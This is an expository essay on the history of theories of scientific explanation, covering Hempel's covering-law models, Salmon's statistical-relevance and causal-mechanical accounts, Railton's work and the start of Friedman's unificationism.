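# Salmon's causal-mechanical account of explanation and the new mechanism in philosophy of science

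## Explanation by laws and by statistics, 1948 to the late 1970s

The American philosopher of science Wesley Salmon (1925–2001) developed the causal-mechanical account of explanation, which holds that to explain an event is to show how it fits into the world's network of causes. From the 1990s, a group of philosophers called the new mechanists changed and extended the idea by explaining a phenomenon in terms of the organised parts and activities responsible for it. Salmon developed his account from two earlier theories, one that explains events by laws of nature and another, his own, that explains them by statistics.

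A sharp drop in a barometer's reading lets us predict a storm some hours ahead, but it does not explain the storm. The fall in atmospheric pressure does, because it causes both the drop in the reading and the storm. Few people would dispute this, but it is much harder to say in general terms why one fact explains the storm while another, which predicts it about as well, is only a sign of it.

### The deductive-nomological model

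Modern discussion of explanation begins with Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). Hempel was a logical empiricist, and logical empiricists distrusted notions such as cause and necessity unless they were defined in testable terms. He and Oppenheim proposed that an explanation is an argument. In their opening example, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury column first drops and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. This explanation contains statements of particular conditions (the tube is glass, it holds mercury, it is now in hot water) and general laws (how glass and mercury expand, how slowly glass conducts heat). Together, these statements entail that the column will drop and then rise.

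Hempel and Oppenheim called the sentence that describes what happened the explanandum, and the sentences that account for it the explanans. If C₁, …, Cₖ state the particular conditions and L₁, …, Lᵣ the laws, the explanandum E follows from the Cs and Ls together. They set four conditions:

1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains at least one general law, and the derivation needs it.
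3. The explanans has empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test it.
4. The sentences in the explanans are true.

This is the deductive-nomological (DN) model, from the Greek *nomos*, law. It is the deductive form of the covering-law model, so called because a law "covers" the event. Laws themselves can be explained in the same way. For example, Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth. Hempel and Oppenheim required the explanans to be true, not just well confirmed, because otherwise an explanation could be correct in one decade and cease to be correct in the next, as evidence came in. They preferred to say that such an explanation had never been correct.

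On this view explanation and prediction share one logical form, so the same premises can be used to predict an event beforehand or explain it afterwards. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel drew from this an account of understanding, on which we understand why an event happened when the argument shows that, given the circumstances and the laws, it "was to be expected".

Much then depends on what a law is. Hempel contrasted the statement that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the statement that all members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Both may be true, but only the gas law helps to explain anything or supports claims about what would have happened. A sample of oxygen would have expanded if someone had heated it at constant pressure, but joining the board would not have made Robert Crocker bald. Hempel admitted that he could not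 define the difference. In *The First Decade (1948-57)*, Salmon used two examples to show that general form is not enough to make a true statement a law. Perhaps no sphere of gold in the universe has a mass above 100,000 kilograms, and certainly no sphere of enriched uranium does. The gold statement, if true, is true by accident, but the uranium statement is a matter of law, because a few kilograms are enough for a runaway chain reaction.

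### Derivations that do not explain

Critics found arguments that satisfy all four conditions but explain nothing, even if we take the notion of law for granted. Salmon collected them in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a chapter of his 1989 history of the subject.

The flagpole comes from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. A pole of height h stands on level ground with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow has length s = h / tan θ. A 10-metre pole with the sun at 45 degrees casts a 10-metre shadow, and the derivation explains the shadow's length. But the equation also gives h = s × tan θ, and from the shadow and the same law one can deduce the height of the pole. Nobody thinks that the shadow explains why the pole is 10 metres tall. The condition at fault is deducibility: a deduction can run in either direction along an equation, while explanation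 here runs only from pole to shadow. (Philip Kitcher later offered a way to recover the direction without starting from causes.)

The barometer example shows that requiring a law is too weak a condition on explanation. Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever the reading drops sharply. The drop and the law then entail the storm. The law is general and the derivation needs it, but it only connects two effects of a common cause. Requiring the explaining facts to come earlier would not help, because the reading drops before the storm breaks. Hempel considered such a requirement and declined to adopt it, although without one the DN model lets an astronomer "explain" a lunar eclipse by the positions of the sun, earth and moon a week afterwards.

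In Salmon's favourite example, John Jones has been taking his wife's birth control pills. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and so Jones has avoided pregnancy. The requirement that the derivation need the law does not exclude this argument, because the conclusion does not follow without the generalisation about men and pills. But Jones would not have become pregnant without the pills either. A premise can therefore be indispensable to an argument even though the fact it mentions makes no difference to the outcome, and such an irrelevant fact ruins an explanation without making the argument invalid. Henry Kyburg had already made the same point with table salt that dissolves in water after someone has cast a dissolving spell on it.

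A defender of the DN model can deny that the sentences about barometers and pills are laws, but then needs a principled test that excludes them and keeps the gas law. No such test has won general agreement.

The obvious diagnosis is that the shadow does not cause the pole's height, the reading does not cause the storm, and the pills do not cause Jones's condition. Hempel could not simply add "cause" to his conditions, because he thought causal claims themselves needed analysis. His view is clearest in his reply to Michael Scriven, who had argued that explanations need no laws. In Scriven's example, someone's knee strikes a desk and an inkwell tips over. Scriven held that the impact of the knee explains the spill, and that a person who says so has stated one particular fact and no law. He granted that a law might be cited if somebody challenged the explanation, but he thought it would then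 justify the explanation rather than complete it.

Hempel answered that the word "caused" already implies a law. To say that the impact caused the spill, and did not merely precede it, is to claim tacitly that some regularity links impacts of that kind with spills of that kind. Speakers leave such regularities out because they are obvious. Hempel compared this explanation to the remark that a lump of butter melted because someone put it into a hot frying pan, which would become a DN argument if it were spelled out in full.

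This reply is a fair account of how people abbreviate explanations, but the earlier cases are counterexamples to its account of causation. Barometer readings are regularly related to storms, and men's pill-taking to their failure to conceive. If "caused" added only a regularity to "came before", the drop in the reading would cause the storm. The reply therefore saves the claim that explanations involve laws only by relying on a theory of causation that is at least incomplete.

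### Statistical explanation and high probability

Many explanations rest on laws that hold only for the most part. Hempel gave the first systematic treatment of these in 1962 and improved it in 1965. His standard case is again a John Jones, who has a streptococcus infection, takes penicillin and recovers quickly. Most such infections clear up quickly under penicillin, though not all, and so the recovery does not follow deductively. In the inductive-statistical (IS) model the explanans gives it strong support instead:

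- The probability of G, given F, is r.
- The individual b is F.
- So, with inductive probability r, b is G.

Here F stands for having the infection and receiving penicillin, G for quick recovery, and r must be close to 1. As in the DN model, the explanation shows that the event was to be expected, but with high probability rather than certainty.

Hempel saw that adding a premise can reverse a strong statistical argument, a defect that valid deductions do not share. Penicillin makes a quick recovery from a streptococcus infection probable, but some strains resist it. If Jones has a resistant strain, one argument with true premises makes his quick recovery probable and another makes it improbable. In a similar example from *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness*, Hempel (1968) supposes that people infected with the malaria parasite develop malaria with probability 0.9, while carriers of a certain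 blood trait stay free of it with probability 0.95. Both statistical laws apply to a carrier who catches the parasite, but they support opposite outcomes.

Hempel's remedy was the requirement of maximal specificity. Roughly, if what we know places Jones in some narrower class than F, the probability of G in that class must also be r. Someone who knows that Jones's strain is resistant may not use the general recovery rate with penicillin. Whether an IS argument is acceptable therefore depends on what people know at the time. Hempel accepted this consequence, which does not arise for deductive explanations.

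Salmon argued in a paper he read in 1963 that the whole approach was mistaken. The IS model lets a dose of vitamin C explain recovery from a cold, because almost all colds clear up within a week of taking it. But almost all colds clear up within a week anyway. Salmon (1971) observed in *Statistical Explanation* that the requirement of maximal specificity does not exclude this case. The requirement rules out classes that are too broad, but "people with colds who take vitamin C" is too narrow.

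High probability is not necessary for explanation either. Scriven had pointed to paresis, a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose earlier infection went untreated. About a quarter of them develop it. A doctor should therefore predict that a patient with untreated syphilis will not develop paresis, but if he does, the untreated infection explains it. Salmon concluded that an explanation depends on whether the facts it cites change the probability of the outcome. Similarly, to find out whether a treatment works, a researcher has to compare recovery rates among treated and untreated patients, because a high rate among the treated does not show on its own that the treatment helped.

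### The statistical relevance model

Salmon developed this idea into a model. Within a class A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B when P(B | A.C) ≠ P(B | A), that is, when the probability of B among the As that are also C differs from its probability among As in general. Taking birth control pills is therefore relevant to pregnancy among women but not among men, whose probability of pregnancy is zero whether or not they take the pills.

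To explain why a member of A has B, one divides A into non-overlapping cells that together cover all of A. The probability of B must differ from cell to cell, and each cell must be homogeneous, meaning that no further factor would split it into parts with different probabilities of B. The explanation consists of the probability of B in A as a whole, the probability of B in each cell, and the cell to which the individual belongs.

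Streptococcus patients again serve as an example, with invented figures. Suppose that only treatment and the type of strain matter to quick recovery.

| Penicillin | Strain | Probability of quick recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Non-resistant | 0.9 |
| Yes | Resistant | 0.4 |
| No | Non-resistant | 0.4 |
| No | Resistant | 0.4 |

Three of the four combinations of treatment and strain have the same probability of quick recovery, 0.4, so they form a single cell. Treated patients with a non-resistant strain form the other cell, with a probability of 0.9. If 60 per cent of all patients are in this second cell, the probability of quick recovery in the whole class is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. Jones, who took penicillin and had a non-resistant strain, recovered quickly. The explanation is that the overall probability is 0.7, that the cells have probabilities 0.4 and 0.9, and that Jones belongs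 to the second. It cannot include his birthday, because that would not change the 0.9. If patients in his cell who were under forty turned out to have a 0.95 probability of quick recovery and older ones 0.8, the cell would not be homogeneous and the partition would have to be finer.

No step in this infers that Jones recovers. An explanation, for Salmon, is a body of relevant information and not an argument at all.

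Smith, who was treated but had a resistant strain, also recovered quickly. His probability of doing so was 0.4, below one half and below the 0.7 for patients in general, so the IS model cannot explain his recovery. Salmon's model explains it in the same way as Jones's, using the same partition and probabilities but a different cell. If Brown is in Smith's cell and does not recover quickly, the same information explains that too.

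Salmon knew that many readers would object to this. He began his defence with inherently chancy processes. If Smith's cell is homogeneous, nothing relevant distinguishes Smith from Brown. Four in ten patients in that cell recover quickly, and anyone who knows the partition and its probabilities knows everything relevant. No further fact made Smith one of the four, so the improbable outcome is understood as well as the probable one.

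The defence works better for radioactive decay, which physicists usually take to be irreducibly chancy, than for medicine, where Smith and Brown almost certainly differ in some way nobody has measured. Salmon called a class epistemically homogeneous when we suspect a relevant division but do not know how to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out a rival reading even for decay. Quantum mechanics might explain why an atom has a certain probability of decaying, but not explain the individual decay. That would need no special statistical model, because the probability follows deductively from the theory.

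### Screening off, and what probabilities leave open

Relevance alone does not dispose of the barometer, because storms are more frequent after a drop in the reading than at other times. For this Salmon needed a notion that he took from his teacher, Hans Reichenbach. A factor Z *screens off* X from Y when X is relevant to Y taken by itself but adds nothing once Z is given:

P(Y | X.Z) = P(Y | Z)

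Suppose that 80 per cent of falls in pressure are followed by a storm, that storms never occur without a fall in pressure, and that one in ten drops in a barometer reading is due to a faulty instrument. Suppose also that whether a barometer registers a fall has no bearing on whether that fall brings a storm. The probability of a storm after a drop in the reading is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. After a fall in pressure it is 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 if we learn that the reading dropped too. The pressure therefore screens off the reading, but the reading does not screen off the pressure, because learning that the pressure really fell raises the probability from 0.72 to 0.8. This asymmetry lets the statistical-relevance model keep the pressure and discard the reading.

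It looks as if the statistics have found the cause. They have not, quite. Screening off holds when Z is a common cause of X and Y, but it holds equally when X causes Z and Z causes Y. Assume, as is standard, that once the direct causes of a factor are given, it is independent of everything except its own effects. The probability of all three occurring together is then

- for the common cause: P(Z) × P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z);
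- for the chain: P(X) × P(Z | X) × P(Y | Z).

The last terms are identical, and the first two terms in each line multiply to the probability that X and Z both occur. The same holds for every other combination of occurrence and absence, so any set of frequencies that fits the common cause also fits the chain.

A theory on which the falling barometer needle lowers the air pressure, and the low pressure brings the storm, fits the weather records exactly as well as the true theory. More years of records would not separate them. We can rule out the false theory only because we know how a barometer works and how air presses on it. Salmon's model had assumed that statistical relevance would fully capture causal relations, and cases like this show that it cannot. By 1984 he had stopped trying to define causes by probabilities alone and was looking to causal processes, the physical connections that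 run from a cause to its effect, for what was missing.

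## Salmon's account of 1984: processes, marks and interactions

Eight of the 2,235 soldiers who took part in manoeuvres at an American nuclear test called Smoky later developed leukaemia. That is well under one per cent, but higher than the normal rate. On the statistical relevance model, a soldier's distance from the blast helps to explain his illness because it changes the probability of leukaemia. In *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, a lecture of 1978 that he reprinted in *Causality and Explanation* (1998), Salmon decided that one also has to explain why distance is relevant, which requires physics. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fission gives off gamma radiation, and a gamma ray travels from the bomb to the soldier and alters one of his cells.

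Salmon developed this idea in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984). James Woodward, in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation* (1989), summarised Salmon's view of explanation as having two stages. One first collects the statistically relevant factors, which serve as evidence. One then gives the causal account of why they are relevant, and only this stage explains.

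The second stage needs a theory of what connects a cause to its effect. David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that we observe one event following another but never a connection between them. Salmon thought Hume had failed to find the connection because he pictured causes and effects as links in a chain. However many links one inserts, one can still ask what joins each to the next. Salmon proposed that the connection is a continuous process. A point on a continuous line has no adjacent point, so the question of what joins one to the next does not arise.

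### Causal processes and pseudo-processes

For Salmon, a process is anything that keeps some consistency of structure over time. A baseball on its way from the bat to a window is a process, while its collision with the window is an event. A pulse of light and a stationary rock are also processes. A cloud's shadow also keeps its structure as it crosses a field, but it does not seem to cause anything.

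Bertrand Russell had come close to this notion in 1948 with his "causal lines". A causal line is a series of events such that, given some of them, we can infer something about the others, whatever may be happening elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* reports two objections by Salmon. The first is that Russell defined causal lines by what people can infer, although most causal processes in the history of the universe went on without any people. The second is that the definition does not exclude shadows, because we can predict a shadow's path as well as a ball's.

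To separate causal processes from pseudo-processes, Salmon imagined a spotlight rotating at the centre of a large, dark, circular building, so that a spot of white light moves round the wall. If someone puts a red filter in the beam near the lamp, the light that passes through it stays red all the way to the wall. If someone holds the filter against the wall instead, the spot turns red where it crosses the filter and becomes white again once it moves on. The light travelling from the lamp to the wall is a causal process, and the spot travelling round the wall is a pseudo-process. Someone could keep the spot red by running round the wall with the filter, but that would take continual interference, whereas the light in the beam stays red after passing through the filter once.

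The distinction also matters in physics, because special relativity rules out signals that travel faster than light. If the lamp turns once a second and the wall is about 50,000 kilometres away, the spot moves at roughly the speed of light, and it would move faster on a more distant wall. Salmon found a natural example in the pulsar in the Crab nebula, a star about 6,500 light years away that sweeps a beam of radiation past us 30 times a second. At our distance, the spot of radiation moves at about 4 × 10¹³ times the speed of light. This does not violate relativity, because nobody can use the spot to send a message. An observer who turns it red as it passes conveys nothing to another observer farther along its path.

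### Mark transmission and the "at-at" theory

Salmon took this test from Reichenbach, who introduced it in 1928 to try to define the direction of time. A mark is a local change to a process, such as the redness of the light or a scrape on a car's wing. A process is causal if it can transmit a mark, even if it isn't carrying one, so an unmarked pulse of white light is as much a causal process as a red one.

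The word "can" ought to worry an empiricist, because an ability to transmit marks sounds like one of the hidden powers Hume warned against. Salmon (1977) answered with an idea from the debate over Zeno's arrow. Zeno argued that at each instant an arrow in flight is where it is, and so never moves. Russell replied that motion is a pairing of instants with positions. To move from A to B is to be *at* the points in between *at* the corresponding times, and there is no further fact about how the arrow gets from one point to another.

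On the "at-at" theory, a process transmits a mark from A to B when the mark is present at B and at every stage in between, without further interventions. One can check this with a white card, which shows red wherever it is held in the beam beyond the filter. Salmon expected some readers to find this answer too trivial to take seriously, and pointed out that the same move had resolved a paradox about 2,500 years old. The condition that there be no further interventions is needed because without it the spot would count as transmitting its redness whenever someone ran along the wall with the filter.

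Nancy Cartwright found a case that satisfies the condition and still gives the wrong result. Suppose someone fits a red lens to the lamp a few nanoseconds before the spot reaches a red filter on the wall. In a room with a radius of three metres, light takes ten nanoseconds to reach the wall, so the filter can turn the spot red just before the first light from the new lens arrives. The spot then stays red without further interference at the wall. By the at-at theory, the spot has transmitted a mark, although it is a pseudo-process and stays red because of the lens.

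To exclude such cases, Salmon added a clause about what would have happened otherwise. The principle of mark transmission in the 1984 book amounts to this:

1. Without interactions with other processes, the process P would keep a characteristic Q unchanged from A to B.
2. A single local interaction at A changes Q into Q*.
3. P then shows Q* at B and at every stage between A and B, without additional interactions.

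If all three hold, P transmits the mark from A to B. The first condition fails in Cartwright's case, because the spot would have turned red even without the filter on the wall. Elliott Sober later noted that Salmon had written "if" where he needed "if and only if". With "if" alone, the principle could not show that a process that fails the conditions is a pseudo-process.

The new clause solves the problem, but it makes the theory depend on claims about what would have happened, which nobody can observe. Salmon had wanted a theory that relied only on what observation can establish. He replied that experiments can test such claims. For instance, one can send many pulses of light to the wall, put the filter in the way of half of them, chosen at random, and compare. The comparison gives good evidence about how a particular pulse would have behaved without the filter, but it leaves open what makes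 such a claim true. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, part of his 1989 history of the subject, Salmon admitted that he had no analysis of these counterfactual claims and regretted that he had found no way to do without them. Philip Kitcher made them the centre of his attack on the theory.

### Causal interactions

Marks begin in interactions, so Salmon had to define interactions too. Two beams of light that cross are not a causal interaction, because they interfere only where they overlap and then travel on unchanged. When two billiard balls collide, their intersection is a causal interaction because both leave with a new speed and direction.

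Let two processes, P₁ and P₂, intersect at a place and time S. Before S, P₁ has a characteristic Q and P₂ has a characteristic R, and each would have kept its characteristic if the other had not been there. The intersection is a causal interaction if and only if, for a stretch of time immediately after S, P₁ has a changed characteristic Q* and P₂ has a changed characteristic R*. The shadow of a passing car bends as it crosses a signpost but regains its shape at once, so the shadow and the post do not interact.

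Salmon called what happens in interactions *production* and what happens along processes *propagation*. Fission produces a gamma ray, the ray propagates the explosion's influence through space, and the ray's collision with a cell produces a change that the cell carries forward in time.

These definitions seem circular, because a causal process is one that can transmit a mark, a mark comes from an interaction, and an interaction looks like a meeting of causal processes. In *Causality without Counterfactuals*, Salmon (1994) explained that interactions are logically prior in the theory, although his book had introduced processes first. He started from two non-causal notions, processes of every kind (including shadows) and their crossings in space and time. An interaction is a crossing after which both processes stay changed, and a causal process is one that can carry such a change. This avoids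 circularity under the 1984 wording, which requires only that the changes persist for a while. But in 1994 Salmon wrote that each process must transmit its change. Since he also defined transmission by the absence of further interactions, that wording makes the definitions circular again.

The definition also does not fit some interactions, because it assumes that two processes meet and two go on. When a hen lays an egg, one process becomes two, and when a snake swallows a mouse, two become one. Salmon mentioned such cases in 1984 but did not know how to handle them.

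### Conjunctive and interactive forks

Many correlations hold between events that never touch. If all the students in a dormitory fall ill on the same night, we suspect the dinner. Reichenbach had described the probabilities in such cases, and Salmon kept his name for the pattern, the *conjunctive fork*. Let A and B be the two effects and C the common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* lists four conditions:

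- P(A.B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A.B | not-C) = P(A | not-C) × P(B | not-C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not-C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not-C)

By the first two conditions, A and B are independent of each other once we know whether C has occurred. By the last two, C makes each of them more probable. It follows that A and B are correlated overall, and by how much:

P(A.B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not-C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not-C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not-C)]

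As long as C sometimes occurs and sometimes does not, every factor on the right is positive. Suppose that the dinner is bad one night in ten, and that each student independently falls ill with probability 0.5 after a bad dinner and 0.02 after a good one. Each student is then ill on 6.8 per cent of nights. If two students' illnesses were uncorrelated, both would be ill on about 0.46 per cent of nights. Both are actually ill on about 2.5 per cent, more than five times as often, although neither infects the other.

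Reichenbach held that forks of this kind open only towards the future. When all the lights in a district go out together, a power failure explains it, not the looting that follows, even though the looting is also linked to every dark window. Salmon thought that explanations get their direction in time from this asymmetry.

However, Salmon pointed out that three events can satisfy the four conditions even when none of the events is a common cause of the other two. He therefore also required causal processes running from C to A and from C to B.

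Bas van Fraassen convinced him that some common causes do not fit the pattern at all. In Compton scattering, a high-energy photon strikes an electron, and a photon of lower energy emerges while the electron flies off. Suppose that, given an incoming photon of energy E, the probability is 0.1 that the emerging photon has energy E₁ and 0.1 that the electron has energy E₂, where E₁ and E₂ add up to approximately E. Because the collision conserves energy, each of these results occurs only if the other does. The probability of both is therefore 0.1, and not 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Salmon called this an *interactive fork*:

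P(A.B | C) > P(A | C) × P(B | C)

Here the common cause does not screen off one effect from the other. The same can happen on a pool table when the balls lie so that if the eight ball goes into one pocket, the cue ball will almost certainly go into another. But a critic could reply that "the shot" describes the cause too coarsely, and that the exact speed and angle of the shot would screen off one result from the other. Salmon preferred Compton scattering because there is good reason to believe it is irreducibly a matter of chance, so no finer description of the cause would screen off one effect from the other.

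Salmon had hoped to define causal interaction by this inequality, but by 1984 he thought a statistical definition inadvisable. One difficulty is that when C makes both A and B certain, both sides of the inequality equal 1, so the probabilities no longer distinguish an interactive fork from a conjunctive one. He called this limiting case a perfect fork. Defining interaction by lasting changes avoids this problem.

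### Perrin and the reality of molecules

Salmon also used common causes to argue that unobservable entities exist. His theory needs such an argument because a hidden mechanism can explain something only if it exists. At the beginning of the twentieth century, many scientists did not believe in atoms and molecules, and some who used the molecular theory of gases regarded molecules as useful fictions.

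The evidence that changed their minds concerned Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance. A mole is the amount whose mass in grams equals the substance's molecular weight. The French physicist Jean Perrin made spheres of gamboge, a yellow resin, less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, and studied their constant, irregular motion, known as Brownian movement. If collisions with molecules cause this motion, the average kinetic energy of a sphere should equal that of a molecule. One can then calculate the mass of a single molecule, and so the number in a mole, from the mass of the spheres, the rate at which they spread and the average speed of the molecules.

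If this were the only evidence, a sceptic could easily reply that the spheres behave *as if* molecules were striking them. But there are quite different ways to find Avogadro's number. An electric current through a solution of a silver salt deposits one mole of silver for every 96,487 coulombs of charge. Each silver ion needs the charge of one electron, 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 6.02 × 10²³, which agrees with the result from Brownian movement within experimental error. Perrin listed thirteen methods that agreed in this way, and concluded that the existence of molecules had "a probability bordering on certainty". In the 1984 book, Salmon worked through five of them: Brownian movement, electrolysis, the helium produced by alpha radiation, the diffraction of X-rays by crystals, and the radiation of hot bodies.

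He argued that without molecules the agreement would be a miracle, as if the number of grapes picked in California each year equalled the number of coffee beans grown in Brazil. The common cause of the agreement is that matter consists of particles.

This argument is persuasive, but the case is not quite a conjunctive fork. The conditions for a fork compare how often A and B occur with C and without it, and we cannot observe how often such experiments would agree if there were no molecules. Salmon noted that the common cause in this case is a constant underlying structure, not an event. In later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he combined the argument with Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. He thought that a hypothesis attributing an agreement to a common cause deserves a higher initial probability than one attributing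 it to coincidence. This version does not require a comparison with a world without molecules, but an opponent can dispute the initial probabilities.

### Etiological and constitutive explanation

On Salmon's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a causal explanation can trace the processes and interactions that lead up to an event (the *etiological* aspect) and also describe those that make it up (the *constitutive* aspect). Suppose that the pressure in a car tyre rises on a hot afternoon. The etiological aspect of the explanation is that sunlight warmed the rubber, which warmed the air inside. The constitutive aspect is that air molecules strike the inside of the tyre and rebound, and they strike harder and more often as the air gets warmer. Together these impacts are the pressure, rather than an earlier cause of it.

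Salmon left the constitutive aspect largely undeveloped. Marks, processes and forks are tools for showing how influence gets from one place and time to another. They do not distinguish the processes inside a thing that make up the explanandum from those that merely go on in the same place. Radio waves passing through the tyre are causal processes, but they are not part of its pressure. A theory of constitutive explanation would need a principle that excludes them. Salmon also did not define what a mechanism is. As Campaner observed in a commentary that shares the title of Salmon's book, Salmon built his theory piece by piece from the notions of process, production and propagation.

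Woodward showed how much this leaves open even for gases, one of Salmon's favourite subjects. Salmon held that the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, does not explain how a gas behaves, because it cites no causal processes, whereas the theory of molecules does explain it. But nobody can trace the path of every molecule in a container of gas, and it explains very little to say that gases consist of molecules, that these collide in accordance with Newton's laws, and that the gas law somehow results. Textbooks of statistical mechanics take a middle course, starting from general assumptions about the spread of molecular speeds and the forces in collisions, and then solving an equation for the behaviour of the gas as a whole. Woodward asked how much of this one has to provide to specify a mechanism. Salmon's definitions do not settle the matter, because they concern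 individual processes and the points where two of them cross.

### Three conceptions of explanation

In the late 1970s Salmon came to think that the quarrels over models of explanation reflected a deeper disagreement about what an explanation is. Articles by D. H. Mellor and Alberto Coffa led him to distinguish three conceptions, which he later summarised in a symposium paper, *Scientific Explanation* (1985):

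- On the *epistemic* conception, at least in Hempel's version, an explanation is an argument which shows that the event was to be expected.
- On the *modal* conception, an explanation shows that the event had to happen.
- On the *ontic* conception, an explanation shows how the event fits into the patterns, above all the causal patterns, that exist in the world.

If the world is deterministic, the conceptions of explanation differ little. Someone who knew all the laws and the complete state of the world at one moment could deduce any later event, which would show both that it had to happen and where it belongs in the pattern of causes. The conceptions diverge if some events happen by chance.

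On the modal conception, explaining an event means showing that it had to happen, so chance events cannot be explained. Mellor tried to avoid this by allowing degrees of necessity, with the explaining facts coming closer to necessitating an event the more probable they make it. Salmon objected that measuring these degrees requires assigning a probability to every statement in the language before any evidence is available. There are infinitely many ways to do this, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

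Salmon again objected to the high probability that Hempel's version of the epistemic conception demands, this time using Mendel's peas as his example. In a certain population, each plant has a probability of 3/4 of bearing red flowers and 1/4 of bearing white ones, and a person who knows the genetics understands both outcomes equally well. Salmon called the question of how high a probability must be "profoundly embarrassing" for Hempel's view.

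He also cited biologists' functional explanation of the jackrabbit's large ears, which help to keep it cool in the desert. An animal could keep cool by other means, so the need for cooling does not make large ears certain or even probable. If the explanation is sound, then explanations do not have to show that the explanandum was to be expected. Salmon saw that a follower of Hempel could instead conclude that functional explanations are defective. The pea example is harder to reject in this way, because the same theory accounts for both colours.

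Van Fraassen defended another version of the epistemic conception, on which an explanation is an answer to a why-question and the context determines what counts as relevant. Kitcher and Salmon objected in a joint critique that if any relation may count as relevance, one can choose "astral influence" and explain why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 by citing the positions of the planets at his birth. They concluded that relevance must rest at least partly on objective probabilities, which do not depend on the questioner's beliefs.

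Salmon chose the ontic conception because it places no such demands on an event. Whether patterns in the world give an event a high, middling or low probability, one can show how the event fits into them. He noticed that Hempel begins *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* by saying that an explanation shows that an event was to be expected, but ends with a similar view to Salmon's own, that it shows that phenomena "fit into a nomic nexus", a network of laws. Salmon would have changed "nomic" to "causal".

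Salmon did not think this choice removed every difficulty. The modal conception depends on necessity, Hempel's version of the epistemic conception on laws, and Salmon's own version of the ontic conception on counterfactuals. Philosophers have found it hard to explain any one of these notions without relying on the others.

### Railton on chance and the ideal explanatory text

Peter Railton arrived at a similar position by criticizing Hempel, who had thought that explanations use laws to make events expectable. Railton, whose dissertation Salmon thought possibly the best work on explanation since Hempel's, argued that being governed by a law and being expectable are different things and can conflict. He therefore kept laws in his account of explanation and dropped expectability. For example, the half-life of uranium-238 is 4.46 billion years, so a given nucleus has a probability of only about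 1.6 in ten billion of decaying within a year. When one does decay, strict statistical laws cover the event, even though nobody had reason to expect it.

In *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978), he explained such a decay, in which the nucleus emits an alpha particle, as follows:

1. Quantum theory entails that every uranium-238 nucleus has probability p of emitting an alpha particle within a period of length t.
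2. This nucleus was a uranium-238 nucleus at the start of such a period.
3. Therefore it had probability p of emitting an alpha particle within that period.
4. It did emit one.

The first two steps entail the third, a statement about the probability p, which can be arbitrarily low. The fourth does not follow from them; Railton added it. Much of the explanation lies in the theory behind the first step. An alpha particle lacks the energy to climb over the barrier that holds it in the nucleus, but quantum mechanics gives it a small chance of tunnelling through. Railton wanted an explanation to include this account of the mechanism as well as the law.

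Railton gave much the same answer as Salmon to the objection that this explains only the probability of the decay. But as Woodward pointed out, the standard calculation of how a particle gets through a barrier does not trace a continuous causal process from one side to the other, so it is unclear how it can explain anything by Salmon's standards. Railton avoids this difficulty because he was more willing to accept explanations that are not causal.

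Everyday explanations contain far less than Railton's four steps. In *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981), he therefore introduced the "ideal explanatory text", an account of everything that bears on why an event happened, including all the laws and mechanisms involved. Nobody will ever write such a text, but a remark is explanatory to the extent that it gives information about what the text would contain. Someone who says that the inkwell tipped over because a knee struck the desk gives a little of this information, even if they cannot state any law. Hempel had to treat the same remark as an argument with most of its premises left out.

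Salmon had an ideal similar to Railton's, the complete causal structure of a region of space and time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difference is that Railton had a text in mind, while Salmon meant the physical processes and interactions themselves. People call different parts of this structure "the cause", depending on their interests, but for Salmon the structure exists independently of what anyone knows or wants to know.

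## Unificationism, 1974 to 1989: many facts from few patterns

Salmon and Railton started from particular events, such as a soldier's leukaemia or the decay of a nucleus. Physicists more often want to explain a regularity, such as why water turns to steam when heated or why the planets obey Kepler's laws. Michael Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, treated regularities as the normal case and asked how an explanation makes us understand them. His answer began unificationism, the view that explaining means deriving many facts from few basic assumptions or patterns.

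### Friedman's proposal

Friedman was dissatisfied with existing accounts of understanding. Hempel had tied understanding to expectation, but a barometer gives us grounds to expect a storm without helping us understand it. Other philosophers held that explanations reduce the unfamiliar to the familiar. But most people are familiar with refrigerators and do not understand them, and physicists explain the familiar reflection of light by electromagnetic waves, which are much less familiar. Stephen Toulmin thought that each period has its own ideals of natural order, which seem to need no explanation. Friedman wanted a more objective sense of understanding, in which Newton, Maxwell and Bohr all helped us understand the world.

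Friedman's example was the kinetic theory of gases. If gases consist of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics, they must approximately obey the Boyle-Charles law (the ideal gas law). Friedman thought that if the theory explained only this, we would just have exchanged one brute fact for another. But the same assumption also yields Graham's law, which describes how fast gases diffuse, and the amounts of heat needed to warm different gases. The laws of mechanics also yield Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies. One fact thus replaces several unconnected ones, and Friedman concluded that science increases our understanding by "reducing the total number of independent phenomena that we have to accept".

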